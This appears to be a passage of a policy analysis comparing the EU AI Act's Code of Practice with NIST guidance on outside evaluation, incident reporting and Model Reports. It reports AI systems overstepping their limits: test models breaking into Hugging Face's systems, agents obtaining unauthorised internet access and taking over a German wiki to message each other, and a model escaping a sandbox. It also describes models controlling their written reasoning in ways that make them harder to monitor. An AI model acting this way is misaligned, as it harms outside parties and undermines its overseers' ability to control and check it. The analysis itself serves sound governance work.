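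A few details emerged from a meeting with companies on 4 August. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the framework would not cover open models, which anyone can download. According to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), from the Chinese business news service Yicai, the Treasury, War and Homeland Security departments lead the design of the benchmark. The Commerce Department, which includes NIST, is only consulted. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. Reuters reported that CAISI plays a role in the testing framework, but the government has not published details of that role.

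The framework may be less voluntary in practice than in name. Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, told Yicai that a company could not refuse once the White House saw a national security risk in its model. Yicai also reported two events that give her claim some support. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic take two models offline, and OpenAI then limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request.

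AI companies made a non-binding pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September. Six companies signed it, with commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Developers of the most advanced models also commit to stress tests and to having independent third-party evaluators audit new capabilities (Leong, 2026, *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* names Meta among the signatories, so Meta has now promised outside audits under the Accord after refusing to sign the EU Code, which includes them.

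Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the pledge's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That seems about right for now, since the administration has not explained how it will monitor the companies, though it is considering whether to give the pledge legal force. No role for NIST has been reported. The pledge could lead companies to hire evaluators who also meet the Code's conditions, but signing it would not show that they had done so.

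### Would a CAISI evaluation count under the Code?

If a signatory with a CAISI agreement wanted to use the results for Appendix 3.5, CAISI would probably qualify as independent, because Congress funds it and it does not depend on the developer for money, operations or management. The Code's definition requires independence only from the signatory and does not exclude government bodies. Pressure from the White House therefore wouldn't disqualify CAISI unless the signatory could use that pressure to control the conclusions. The AI Office might still give less weight to a favourable result from an agency whose mission includes guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

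CAISI's tests fall short more clearly on coverage. Its cyber tests cover one of the four compulsory risks, and its chemical and biological tests cover part of another. NIST's March list of tests did not include radiological or nuclear threats, loss of control or harmful manipulation. The research on cheating is somewhat relevant to loss of control, because a model that cheats in a test is not doing what its developers intended, but this research is far from a full evaluation of that risk. The signatory would need other evaluators for whatever CAISI left out.

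Access would depend on the individual agreement. Privileged access before release and the freedom to attack safeguards are promising, but the signatory would have to confirm that CAISI had enough time and could use the version with the fewest safeguards. The White House framework sets a maximum of 30 days, which contain 20 to 22 weekdays, so the full period would roughly match the Code's example. However, the actual period could be shorter, and the framework covers only cyber capabilities.

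Signatories must also include any available reports from the evaluators in the Model Report they send to the AI Office, as far as confidentiality allows. CAISI shares its results confidentially and might refuse to let a foreign regulator read them. Results from the classified benchmark would be even harder to pass on. Appendix 3.5 does not require a report that the AI Office can read, so CAISI's evaluation might technically count without one. But it would be poor evidence, because the AI Office could not check how CAISI had tested the model or what it had missed.

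A CAISI evaluation could therefore cover cyber offence and part of the weapons risk for a signatory, if the agreement allowed enough access and disclosure. The example developer has no such agreement because it follows only the AI RMF and the Profile, neither of which requires one.

### Too few evaluators, security and cost

The most serious practical objection to Appendix 3.5 is that there may not be enough good evaluators. Few people understand both biological weapons and the testing of language models, and AI companies hire many of them. If hundreds of models pass the computing threshold, as the Code's drafters feared, the few evaluators left could have far more work than they can do. The exemption for companies that fail to find evaluators deals with the shortage, but it also gives them an excuse to search badly. Having to allow for extra uncertainty and justify the exemption to the AI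 Office discourages companies from doing so.

Giving outside evaluators deep access to an unreleased model also creates another way it could be stolen. The Code requires signatories to consider this risk and protect the evaluations accordingly. People who might obtain the model's parameters must undergo background checks, and evaluators can work on the company's premises. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic raise another concern, because a capable model can do damage during a test. Evaluators would need to contain the model as well as keep information about it secret, and some small research groups may not be able to.

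Appendix 3.5 doesn't specify who pays for the outside evaluation. Fees, computing power and engineers' time could be a heavy burden for a small company, though probably a minor one for a company that can afford to train a frontier model. Smaller companies can ask the AI Office for support, but the Code says only that the Office "may" provide it. Signatories can also share testing methods and infrastructure, and they don't have to repeat earlier assessments that are still appropriate. A delay of twenty business days may matter more than the money to a company trying to release a model before a competitor does, but the company can limit the delay by running the outside tests alongside its own.

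### Could internal testing satisfy the Act?

Article 55(1)(a) does not specify who should evaluate the model or carry out the adversarial testing. Recital 114 of the Act, which helps interpret the article but creates no duties, refers to testing "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". The Act's annex on technical documentation likewise covers "internal and/or external" adversarial testing.

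The wording is fairly close to the "and/or" in MEASURE 1.3, and it strongly suggests that internal testing alone can be enough. The Commission could argue that internal testing alone was not "appropriate" for a particular model, especially if the testers had poor tools or too little freedom. It would be harder to argue that every provider needs outsiders. The example developer can therefore leave Appendix 3.5 out of its programme without automatically breaking the law. It can also leave out free access for researchers, since Article 55(1) does not mention it.

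The developer's internal tests would then have to be very good, but its AI risk team works under the head of product, and its cyber result depends on a disputed margin. If the developer commissioned one outside evaluation, cyber offence would be the best subject, because a second team with different tools could show whether 38% was close to the model's real limit. Even if it commissions none, the Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate the model under Article 92 of the Act when the information from the provider is insufficient.

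## Reporting serious incidents

Testing before release will miss some dangers, and the AI Office can respond to them only if it hears about them. Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act therefore requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Under Commitment 9 of the Code, signatories send a first report within 2 to 15 days and follow a list of what to include. NIST's guidance also covers incidents, but it sets no deadline and leaves other laws to determine whether incidents must be reported to a regulator.

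### What counts as a serious incident

Under Article 3(49) of the Act, an incident or malfunction involving an AI system is serious if it results, directly or indirectly, in one of these harms:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights;
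- serious harm to property or the environment.

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) noted that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, and that industry has complained about the confusion. For example, if an attack shuts down a power station for two days, the provider could argue that the disruption was reversible. The European Commission's draft guidance gives practical examples. It is for providers of high-risk AI systems, such as recruitment tools, under Article 73, but it should still be some help to model providers because the definition is the same.

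The definition has no category for cybersecurity. If hackers use a model to copy a hospital's patient records, the incident probably qualifies because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. If they copy a company's source code, it is less clear whether they have done serious harm to property.

The Code sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of a model's parameters. However, its glossary gives priority to the Act's definitions, so a signatory could argue that it needs to report a breach only if one of the four harms has followed. That reading would be risky because a thief might not misuse stolen parameters for months and because, under another recital, signatories are to interpret the Code in light of its aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk.

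Signatories don't have to file a separate report on a near miss, a situation that could have become a serious incident but didn't.

### Finding and recording incidents

Under Measure 9.1, signatories consider identifying serious incidents with the same methods they use to monitor a model after release, such as user feedback and rewards for people who find flaws. They also review police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. Signatories tell users and the companies that build on their models how to use any direct reporting channels.

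Measure 9.2, in the Future of Life Institute edition, has nine items that signatories track, document and report, to the best of their knowledge:

1. when the incident started and ended, at least approximately;
2. the harm and who suffered it;
3. the chain of events that led to it;
4. the model involved;
5. what material is available on the model's involvement;
6. what the signatory has done or intends to do in response;
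7. what it recommends that the authorities do;
8. a root cause analysis, covering the model's outputs, the inputs that produced them and any safeguards that failed;
9. any patterns from monitoring that may be connected to the incident, such as data on near misses.

The report's level of detail depends on how severe the incident is. If the signatory doesn't yet have some of the information, it notes this in the report.

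According to one recital, this work has to start before anything goes wrong because the relevant information is often scattered around a company, which may have lost or overwritten it by the time it learns of an incident. A provider that deletes its logs after a week would struggle to explain an attack from the month before. The same recital confirms that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which may reassure legal departments.

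### The deadlines

The time limit for the first report depends on what the model's involvement led to:

| Consequence | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft of model parameters | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

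The time limit for reporting runs from the day the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved, which may be weeks after the harm. The signatory must report if it reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm, and can't wait for proof. It can miss the deadline only in exceptional circumstances.

The Code allows 10 days to report a death but only 5 to report a hacking incident, probably because an attack may still be in progress and a quick report could limit the damage. The limits of 2, 10 and 15 days also appear in Article 73, for high-risk systems, while the 5-day limit comes from the Code.

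The first report covers only items 1 to 7, so the root cause analysis can come later. The signatory updates its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and must submit a final report on all nine items within 60 days of resolution. To resolve an incident, the signatory must take measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks, so banning one customer's account would rarely be enough. The reports go to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The signatory keeps its documentation for at least five years.

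### Incidents in NIST's guidance

Two subcategories of the AI RMF cover incident reporting. Under GOVERN 4.3, an organisation has practices that enable it to test AI, identify incidents and share information. Under MANAGE 4.3, it communicates incidents and errors to relevant "AI actors", including affected communities. It also follows and documents its processes for tracking, responding to and recovering from those incidents and errors.

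Neither subcategory defines a serious incident or sets a time limit for reporting one. It is also unclear who should receive reports. NIST uses the OECD's definition of AI actors, which covers those who play an active role in an AI system's lifecycle. A customer who deploys the system clearly qualifies, but a foreign regulator probably doesn't.

MANAGE 4.3 goes further than the Code in that the example developer would have to communicate with the people harmed. Commitment 9 requires a signatory to describe the victims to the AI Office, but not to tell the victims themselves.

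One action in the Generative AI Profile, under GOVERN 4.3, is to decide on the minimum contents of an incident report, such as a title, the date, a description, the impacts and the people affected. Actions under MANAGE 4.3 include recording errors, near misses and negative impacts, reviewing how well the company responded to each incident, and reporting incidents in compliance with legal and regulatory requirements. NIST's examples of these requirements are American rules on leaks of health data and crashes of automated vehicles.

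Under that last action, the example developer can't treat reporting as optional, because Article 55(1)(c) legally requires it. But the Profile does not name the AI Office or any general authority for AI incidents, and it sets no deadline. As with GOVERN 1.1, the company has to get the substance of the requirement from the Act. In the United States, reporting deadlines for frontier developers come from state laws such as California's SB 53, not from NIST.

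### NIST's plans for better guidance

In March 2026, NIST published a report on monitoring AI systems after deployment, based on three workshops and a literature review by CAISI. The report recorded repeated calls for guidance on methods including incident monitoring (NIST, 2026).

On 14 May 2026, more than 400 people from government, industry, academia and elsewhere attended a workshop on AI incidents. The resulting report, NIST IR 8621, covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. According to NIST's announcement on 2 November, it examines gaps in preparedness and response, and who should be responsible for what. The work it proposes gives a fair idea of the gaps:

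- an update to SP 800-61, NIST's guidance on responding to cybersecurity incidents;
- possible new resources to help model developers prepare for incidents;
- work on monitoring, collecting evidence and sharing information about incidents;
- clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users.

The division of responsibilities matters because several companies may be involved in one incident. If a customer's AI agent damages someone else's computers, the customer has the agent's instructions and the developer may have the model's outputs, so neither can easily do a root cause analysis alone.

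In its slides for the workshop, *AI Incident Management*, NIST planned to begin with two projects, one on attacks against AI and the other on misuse and malfunction. The second is closer to Commitment 9 and would focus on harm to national security and public safety.

NIST also presented ISO/IEC 25870, a draft international standard on the data that an incident report should contain. Work on the draft has included comparing existing rules, such as the EU AI Act and SB 53. Once ISO publishes the standard, signatories may be able to rely on it for some of the nine items, but it would not specify when to send a report.

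### An invented breach

In an invented case, intruders copy patient records from a group of EU hospitals in late August 2026. On Wednesday 2 September, the hospitals' security consultants send an AI company logs showing that the intruders used its model to write their attack code. The company counts this as a serious cybersecurity breach, so it has five days to report it. It would have 15 days to report the leak of patient data as an infringement of fundamental rights obligations, but the shorter limit applies first.

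The middle column below shows the timetable that would apply to the example developer if it had signed the Code. The right-hand column shows what its NIST procedures would probably have produced by the same dates, assuming it follows the phases in the City of San José's *AI Incident Response Plan*. That plan draws on the AI RMF and SP 800-61, and its phases are preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity.

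| Date | Signatory | Example developer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 September 2026 | Learns that its model was involved | Opens an incident record and starts its analysis |
| 7 September | First report due, on items 1 to 7 | Has blocked the intruders' accounts and contacted the hospitals |
| 5 October | Update due, four weeks after the first report | Has a record of its recovery work |
| 15 October | Resolves the incident | Closes the incident record |
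| 14 December | Final report due, 60 days after resolution | Has reviewed its response and written up the lessons |
| 14 December 2031 | May discard the final report, if it dates from the deadline | Follows its own policy on keeping records |

The signatory has only two full working days between learning of the problem and the day its first report is due, because 7 September 2026 is Labor Day in the United States and follows a weekend. It would need staff on call who know how to file the report.

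The example developer may handle the breach just as well as the signatory does. By 7 September it could have most of the facts for a first report, but no NIST procedure gives it a reason to send them to the AI Office that day. The Profile's action on legal requirements would eventually lead it to file something, though perhaps not until December if its lawyers preferred to wait for the internal review.

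A report in December would be very hard to defend as "without undue delay". The Act doesn't define the phrase, and a non-signatory isn't bound by the Code's five-day limit for reporting such breaches. But the Commission has endorsed the Code, and it would want to know why this company needed more than three months.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The first prominent test of these rules came in July 2026, when two OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking abilities at the time and did not intend the attack. OpenAI's technical report and the companies' public statements give this sequence:

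- **11–13 July:** The models compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announces an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent. Hugging Face has reported it to law enforcement but doesn't know whose model was responsible.
- **17 July:** OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's own data.
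- **19 July:** A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems.
- **20 July:** OpenAI finds evidence that connects its models to the intrusion, and informs Hugging Face.
- **21 July:** OpenAI (2026) discloses its models' role publicly.

A week later, Stan reported that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, had complained that the EU learned of the incident from a corporate blog. But according to Foo (2026) of Reuters, Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had also broken into other companies' systems, had each informed the Commission before going public. Both accounts may be accurate, because a private briefing to the Commission might not reach a member of the Parliament.

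OpenAI has signed the Code. If the five-day limit applied, it ran from about 20 July, and the first report was due on 25 July. OpenAI had briefed the Commission by then, so it would have been on time. It is less clear whether the briefing contained the seven items that a first report needs.

The public wanted more information than it got at first. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that OpenAI had not disclosed which data the models accessed or how long they had access. By 24 July, OpenAI faced growing calls for details, according to Forlini's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). A few days later, Hugging Face published a 23-page account, while OpenAI provided seven bullet points, according to Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026). OpenAI published its full technical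 report in late August.

That report also supports the Code's argument for collecting information before an incident. Its main point is the headline of Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May, an OpenAI team noticed that AI agents were getting internet access they weren't supposed to have. On 27 June, staff followed a security alert to an evaluation in which agents were misusing an internal system, but decided not to stop it. The leaders in charge of incident response did not see how significant the agents' behaviour was. OpenAI now accepts that it could have reacted faster to some early signals.

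At that stage there was probably nothing to report under the Act, because nobody outside OpenAI had suffered serious harm. But a company that tracked near misses carefully, as both the Code and the Generative AI Profile suggest, would have had a better chance of recognizing that the signals were related.

### Did the duty cover models that were not on the market?

A research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage. The other model involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling.

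Küsters argued in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the intrusion probably falls outside the reporting duty. Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Article 55(1)(c) applies to providers of models already on the market. Küsters considers this a structural gap, since companies run their most demanding tests before release. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about this incident in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, but warned that the Act may not cover future incidents.

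GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement is the best reason to think the duty applied. The Code's definition of a model includes versions with few or no safeguards, which suggests that it covers the version OpenAI tested with reduced safeguards, even though customers use a different one. It would also be strange if a provider could take a model out of the Act by switching off its safeguards. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol got into Hugging Face's systems themselves, so the model's role was more than incidental.

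The prototype is a harder case. The Commission's guidelines treat everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model. If the prototype came from the same run as a model on the market, it could count as a version of that model. OpenAI has described it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but that doesn't show whether it shares a run with a marketed model.

Article 2(8) also has an exception for testing in real-world conditions. The Act uses that term for planned trials of an AI system for its intended purpose, so it doesn't fit an accidental escape from a test well, even one that reached Hugging Face's real servers.

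Even if the Act covers the models, the incident counts as serious only if it caused one of the four harms. Hugging Face found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials, but no tampering with its public models and datasets. It had to rebuild systems and replace credentials, which is expensive but may not count as "serious harm to property".

On balance, OpenAI was right to treat the intrusion as something the Commission should know about. If a separate, unreleased model had acted alone, the Act would probably not have required a report. The Code's text is broader, because Commitment 9 applies along "the entire model lifecycle", including development before release. A provider that has never placed a related model on the EU market would probably not accept this broader scope.

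In October the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed that the AI Office had requested information on security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models' use, despite the uncertainty. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) connected the requests to the summer's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), covering the same story, reported that the Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient and that legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies.

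Reporting of OpenAI's other incidents has been inconsistent too. In the spring, its agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to exchange messages, posting about 18,000 times in two months. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reported on 7 September that the Commission had received an incident report. But a spokesperson would not say when OpenAI had sent it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The agents stole nothing and did no measurable harm, so none of the Code's deadlines clearly applied. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that the AI Office knew of another incident, known as RubyGems, and was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal report.

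### Voluntary sharing or mandatory reports?

NIST's approach lets companies decide what to share unless another law applies, and there is a serious case for this. In UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026), Laseter argued that the main aim should be rapid disclosure and joint repair, and that badly designed regulations could discourage companies from coming forward. If a report might lead to a fine, a company's lawyers may interpret "serious incident" as narrowly as they can, and its engineers may write less down.

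Aviation offers some support for this view. American pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA, and the regulator generally doesn't penalise unintentional violations that they report promptly. Many reports describe near misses that nobody else would have noticed. But airlines also have to report accidents, so the voluntary system supplements a mandatory one.

The events of July are weak evidence that voluntary disclosure works. OpenAI went public a day after it made the connection, but Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion, called in the police and found traces of OpenAI's systems in its own investigation, so keeping quiet would have been a large risk. The wiki takeover is a better test of what a company does when no victim is asking questions. Outside researchers brought it to light, and The Next Web, citing Reuters, noted that OpenAI's leadership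 had known about it for weeks before the company confirmed it.

Mandatory reporting wouldn't have solved that problem completely, because a provider can report only what it notices and recognises as serious. Benifei made a similar point in September, calling for the AI Office to obtain access to models and run independent evaluations instead of relying on companies' own reports (Euronews, 2026). But a deadline at least prevents providers from waiting to see whether anyone finds out about an incident before they report it.

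A company can both notify a government body of an incident and share information about it with other companies. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from the May workshop, distinguishes formal notification of a government body from continuous sharing among companies, researchers and governments for collective learning. Reports under the Code are confidential to the extent that EU law requires, so a provider can inform the AI Office without telling its competitors or the press.

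There is little direct evidence on which reporting design works best for AI. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no earlier comprehensive analysis of when particular designs are appropriate, and reported that only China and the EU had reporting mandates for general-purpose AI in July 2025. The most sensible combination is probably mandatory reporting for serious harm and protected, voluntary reporting for near misses. Commitment 9 provides the mandatory reporting but does less for near misses, which appear only as supporting data in reports on serious incidents.

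### What the example developer should change

The example developer has much less freedom in reporting incidents than in allocating responsibility, because the Act itself requires it to report them to the AI Office. The Code adds only the nine items, the exact deadlines and the five-year retention period.

The developer's incident procedure needs fairly few additions: the Act's definition of a serious incident, the AI Office's contact details, the Code's time limits and someone on call with the authority to file. The Commission has published a reporting template for models with systemic risk, which act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes, so the developer doesn't have to design its own. It could choose slightly longer time limits than the Code's and try to justify them, but the time saved by copying the Code's would be worth more than the longer limits.

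## Model reports to the AI Office

Under Commitment 7 of the Code, signatories write a Safety and Security Model Report before they place a model on the market. The report explains what the model can do and why they consider its risks acceptable. Incident reports, by contrast, reach the AI Office only after something has gone wrong. The AI Act does not require companies to send a model report, but it does require technical documentation that the AI Office can ask to see. A company that follows NIST's guidance will have written down much of the same information, but the guidance does not specify who should receive it or by when.

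### What a Model Report contains

The report begins by describing the model. In the Future of Life Institute edition of the Code, Measure 7.1 covers the model's architecture, capabilities and tendencies, how the company trained it and on what data, and how it differs from the company's other models. The company describes how people use the model or probably will, including any use in building, supervising or testing other models. It lists the versions it sells or uses and explains how their safeguards differ. It also specifies how the model should behave: the principles it should follow, which take priority, the topics it should refuse, and the system prompt. With this specification, the AI Office can tell whether odd behaviour is a fault or intended.

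Measure 7.2 covers the reasons for proceeding. The signatory in the invented cyber test would explain why it added 15 points to its model's score, and why its filters and customer vetting were good enough for the tier the model then reached. It would also have to state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which this argument would no longer hold. For example, hackers might find a reliable way past the filters, or outside researchers with better tools might get a score in the next tier. A company that has written down such a condition can't easily explain it away once it is met.

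The signatory also describes how it made the decision and whether outsiders influenced it. Its Safety and Security Framework must already explain any process by which governments can influence such decisions. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request. In a case like that, a signatory would have to mention the government's role in its model report, unless a national security law required it to redact the passage.

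Measure 7.3 is the longest part and contains most of the evidence:

- how the signatory identified and modelled the risks, and its estimate of each one, with a comparison between the model with its safeguards and the model at its most capable;
- all evaluation results that help to explain the risks, with the methods, the scoring and any comparison with human performance;
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
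- the access and resources that internal and external testers received;
- the safety mitigations and their limitations, and the security mitigations and the attackers they should stop;
- in outline, how the signatory intends to develop the model over the next six months, and what new safeguards it plans.

Model reports include the random samples because a score doesn't show why a model failed. In the cyber test, the model failed 62% of the tasks, perhaps because it lacked the skill, refused, or had a tool crash. Suppose crashes spoiled 40 of the 200 attempts. Five random samples would then include at least one crash about 68% of the time. If crashes spoiled only four attempts, the chance would fall to about 10%. Five samples are therefore likely to reveal a common fault but may well miss a rare one. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and the signatory must also include any transcript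 that matters for understanding a risk.

Under Measure 7.4, the signatory adds the outside evaluators' reports and any independent security reviews to the model report, as far as confidentiality allows. The evaluators and reviewers keep control over what they publish, and the signatory doesn't have to agree with them. The signatory also explains why it chose its evaluators or, if it had none, why it was exempt.

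Measure 7.5 covers discoveries with consequences beyond one model. The Code's examples include a scaling law (a regular relationship such as that between computing power and performance) that suggests a new way to improve models, a much more efficient architecture, and a chain of thought that humans find harder to read. Another is a technique for training one model across many separate sites more easily, which could make large training runs harder to notice. The AI Office might learn of these discoveries months before anyone publishes them.

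### Delivery and updates

Signatories give the AI Office access to the report by the time the model goes on the market. They may redact only what a national security law requires them to, so they cannot remove a paragraph to protect a trade secret. The Office does not approve the report before release, so a company can release its model on the day it sends the report.

A signatory can send the full report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim report without delay and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The interim report contains the reasons for proceeding and any changes in the risk landscape. Those are the right parts to send first, but for about three weeks the Office has the company's argument without most of the evidence, while customers are already using the model.

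The signatory must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification is no longer sound. This may be because one of the conditions it listed has come true, or because a serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one. The model may also have gained new tools or a materially different use, or researchers may have developed much better tests. If the signatory deliberately changes the model, it has to finish a full new risk assessment and the update before it releases the change. It should complete other updates within a reasonable time. In either case, the signatory gives the AI Office access within five business days of confirming the update.

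For its most capable models on the market, a signatory also sends an update at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model hasn't changed since the last report, if a more capable model will replace it in less than a month, or if the model is similarly safe to a reference model for every identified risk. The six-month rule may not affect the fastest developers much. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) announced its successor ten weeks later. At that pace, a three-week delay in the full report would last almost a third of a model's time as the company's most capable.

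Each update needs a version number, a date and a changelog that explains what changed and why. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, has a similar log, with six entries by the end of that month. In one, OpenAI corrected health-related scores after finding a misconfigured test. In another, it added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. Launching these agents could well count as a material change in the model's use, which would have required OpenAI to update its Model Report too.

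### The timetable for one release

The Model Report covers one model, or several if the company can't explain them separately. The Safety and Security Framework has its own deadlines. Under Measure 1.1, a signatory confirms its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model meets the condition for systemic risk, and at least two weeks before release. It then has five business days to give the AI Office access, so a company that confirmed its framework two weeks before release could deliver it only a week before release.

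Under Measure 1.3, the signatory reassesses the framework every 12 months after release, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework is inadequate or staff are not following it. The assessment must record each time the signatory departed from the framework since the last assessment, and why. These departures are unusually awkward to report to a regulator, but the record is probably one of the more useful disclosures.

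The dates below are for an invented signatory that notifies the Commission of its first model with systemic risk on 4 January 2027 and releases it on 2 March.

| Date | What the signatory must do |
|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | Confirm the framework, at most four weeks after notification |
| 8 February | Give the AI Office access to the framework, if it confirmed it on 1 February |
| 2 March | Provide the Model Report, or an interim report |
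| 23 March | Provide the full report, if it sent an interim one |
| 2 September | Provide an updated report, if it sent the full one on 2 March and no exception applies |
| 2 March 2028 | Assess the framework |
| 2 March 2037 | Keep the documentation under Measure 10.1 until at least this date |

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) has sections on the contents of Model Reports and on updating them, which a new signatory can use as a starting point.

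### What the public sees

Members of the public have no right to read a Model Report. Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish summaries of their framework and Model Reports "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They can leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. A summary of a Model Report needs only high-level descriptions of the results and mitigations. Signatories do not have to publish a summary for a model that is similarly safe to a reference model.

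The condition gives signatories a lot of discretion, since a company can argue that publication isn't necessary if the AI Office already has the full text. The largest developers publish a lot anyway, partly because other laws require it. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before California's SB 53 required it to, and uses the same document for the EU Code.

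### Checking a system card against the Code

A system card is a developer's published account of a model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is a good one to check, because Anthropic has signed the Code and the card runs to more than 200 pages. The two are the same model with different safeguards, with Fable available for general use and Mythos only to vetted customers.

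The right-hand column lists items for which the card has no section.

| Measure | What the card contains | Items without a section |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1 Description | Training data and methods, the two versions, comparisons with earlier models, and a link to the model's "constitution" | Architecture; system prompt |
| 7.2 Reasons | Conclusions on weapons, autonomy and misalignment, with reasons | Conditions under which the reasons would fail; how the company decided to launch |
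| 7.3 Evidence | Test methods, scores, some human baselines, and safeguards | Random samples; security against theft; plans for the next six months |
| 7.4 Outside reports | Accounts of tests by METR and others | Independent security reviews |
| 7.5 Risk landscape | Signs that the model may be harder to monitor; effects on the pace of AI research | Scaling laws; new architectures; distributed training |

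The card is strongest on evaluation results. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a multimodal virology test, where human experts averaged 0.221. On two longer virology tasks it scored 0.81 and 0.87, both above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. Anthropic says it ran these tests on a version without the usual safeguards because refusals would have lowered the scores. The card also includes unflattering details, such as a chemist who rated the model's help at zero and an outside tester who found that the model had broken out of a sandbox to read files.

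The reasons for proceeding are also fairly clear. Anthropic couldn't be sure whether the model could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, so it assumed the model could and applied the matching safeguards, which works much like a safety margin. Anthropic also raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of recent incidents in cyber tests. Incidents are one of the Code's triggers for updating a report.

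The card leaves open some questions that matter for the Code. On a test of covert influence campaigns, a version of the model with fewer safeguards scored within the range for Anthropic's Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy and used simulated people. Manipulation is one of the Code's four compulsory risks, so a Model Report would have to explain why the risk was acceptable despite the inconclusive test. The card has a section on chemical and biological weapons but none on radiological or nuclear weapons.

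Anthropic's most relevant finding under Measure 7.5 is that Mythos 5.1 is unusually good at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, which Anthropic treats as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Two days later, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. With both reports, the AI Office could ask whether monitoring, a safeguard many developers rely on, is getting weaker across the industry.

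None of the gaps is evidence of a breach. Anthropic doesn't present the card as its Model Report, and a public card doesn't show what the AI Office received. A sensible company wouldn't publish random samples from tests on biological weapons, details of its defences against theft or plans for its next model, so these may well exist only in an unpublished report. Anthropic also publishes some information elsewhere. The contents list of its *Risk Report* (2026), a redacted account of its risks and safeguards as of July, includes a section on the security of model weights. The Code lets signatories refer to documents they have already given the AI Office, so Anthropic could have combined the card, the unredacted risk report and a confidential supplement.

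Later cards probably have similar strengths and gaps. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the card for the next version, focusing on what was new. That card's sections come in much the same order as the previous card's.

### NIST's records

NIST also asks for a lot of documentation, but spreads it across all four functions of the AI RMF. Under GOVERN 1.4, a company establishes its risk management process and its outcomes through transparent policies, procedures and other controls. The company records impacts and residual risk under GOVERN 4.2, MAP 5.1 and MANAGE 1.4. It also documents the system's intended purpose (MAP 1.1), the limits of the system's knowledge (MAP 2.2), the test sets, metrics and tools (MEASURE 2.1), and how far the test results apply outside the test conditions (MEASURE 2.5).

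NIST's guidance is clearer than the Code about unmeasured risks. MEASURE 1.1 includes documenting the risks that a company will not or cannot measure. A signatory to the Code explains its uncertainties and assumptions in various parts of the Model Report, but no Measure requires a plain list of what it didn't test.

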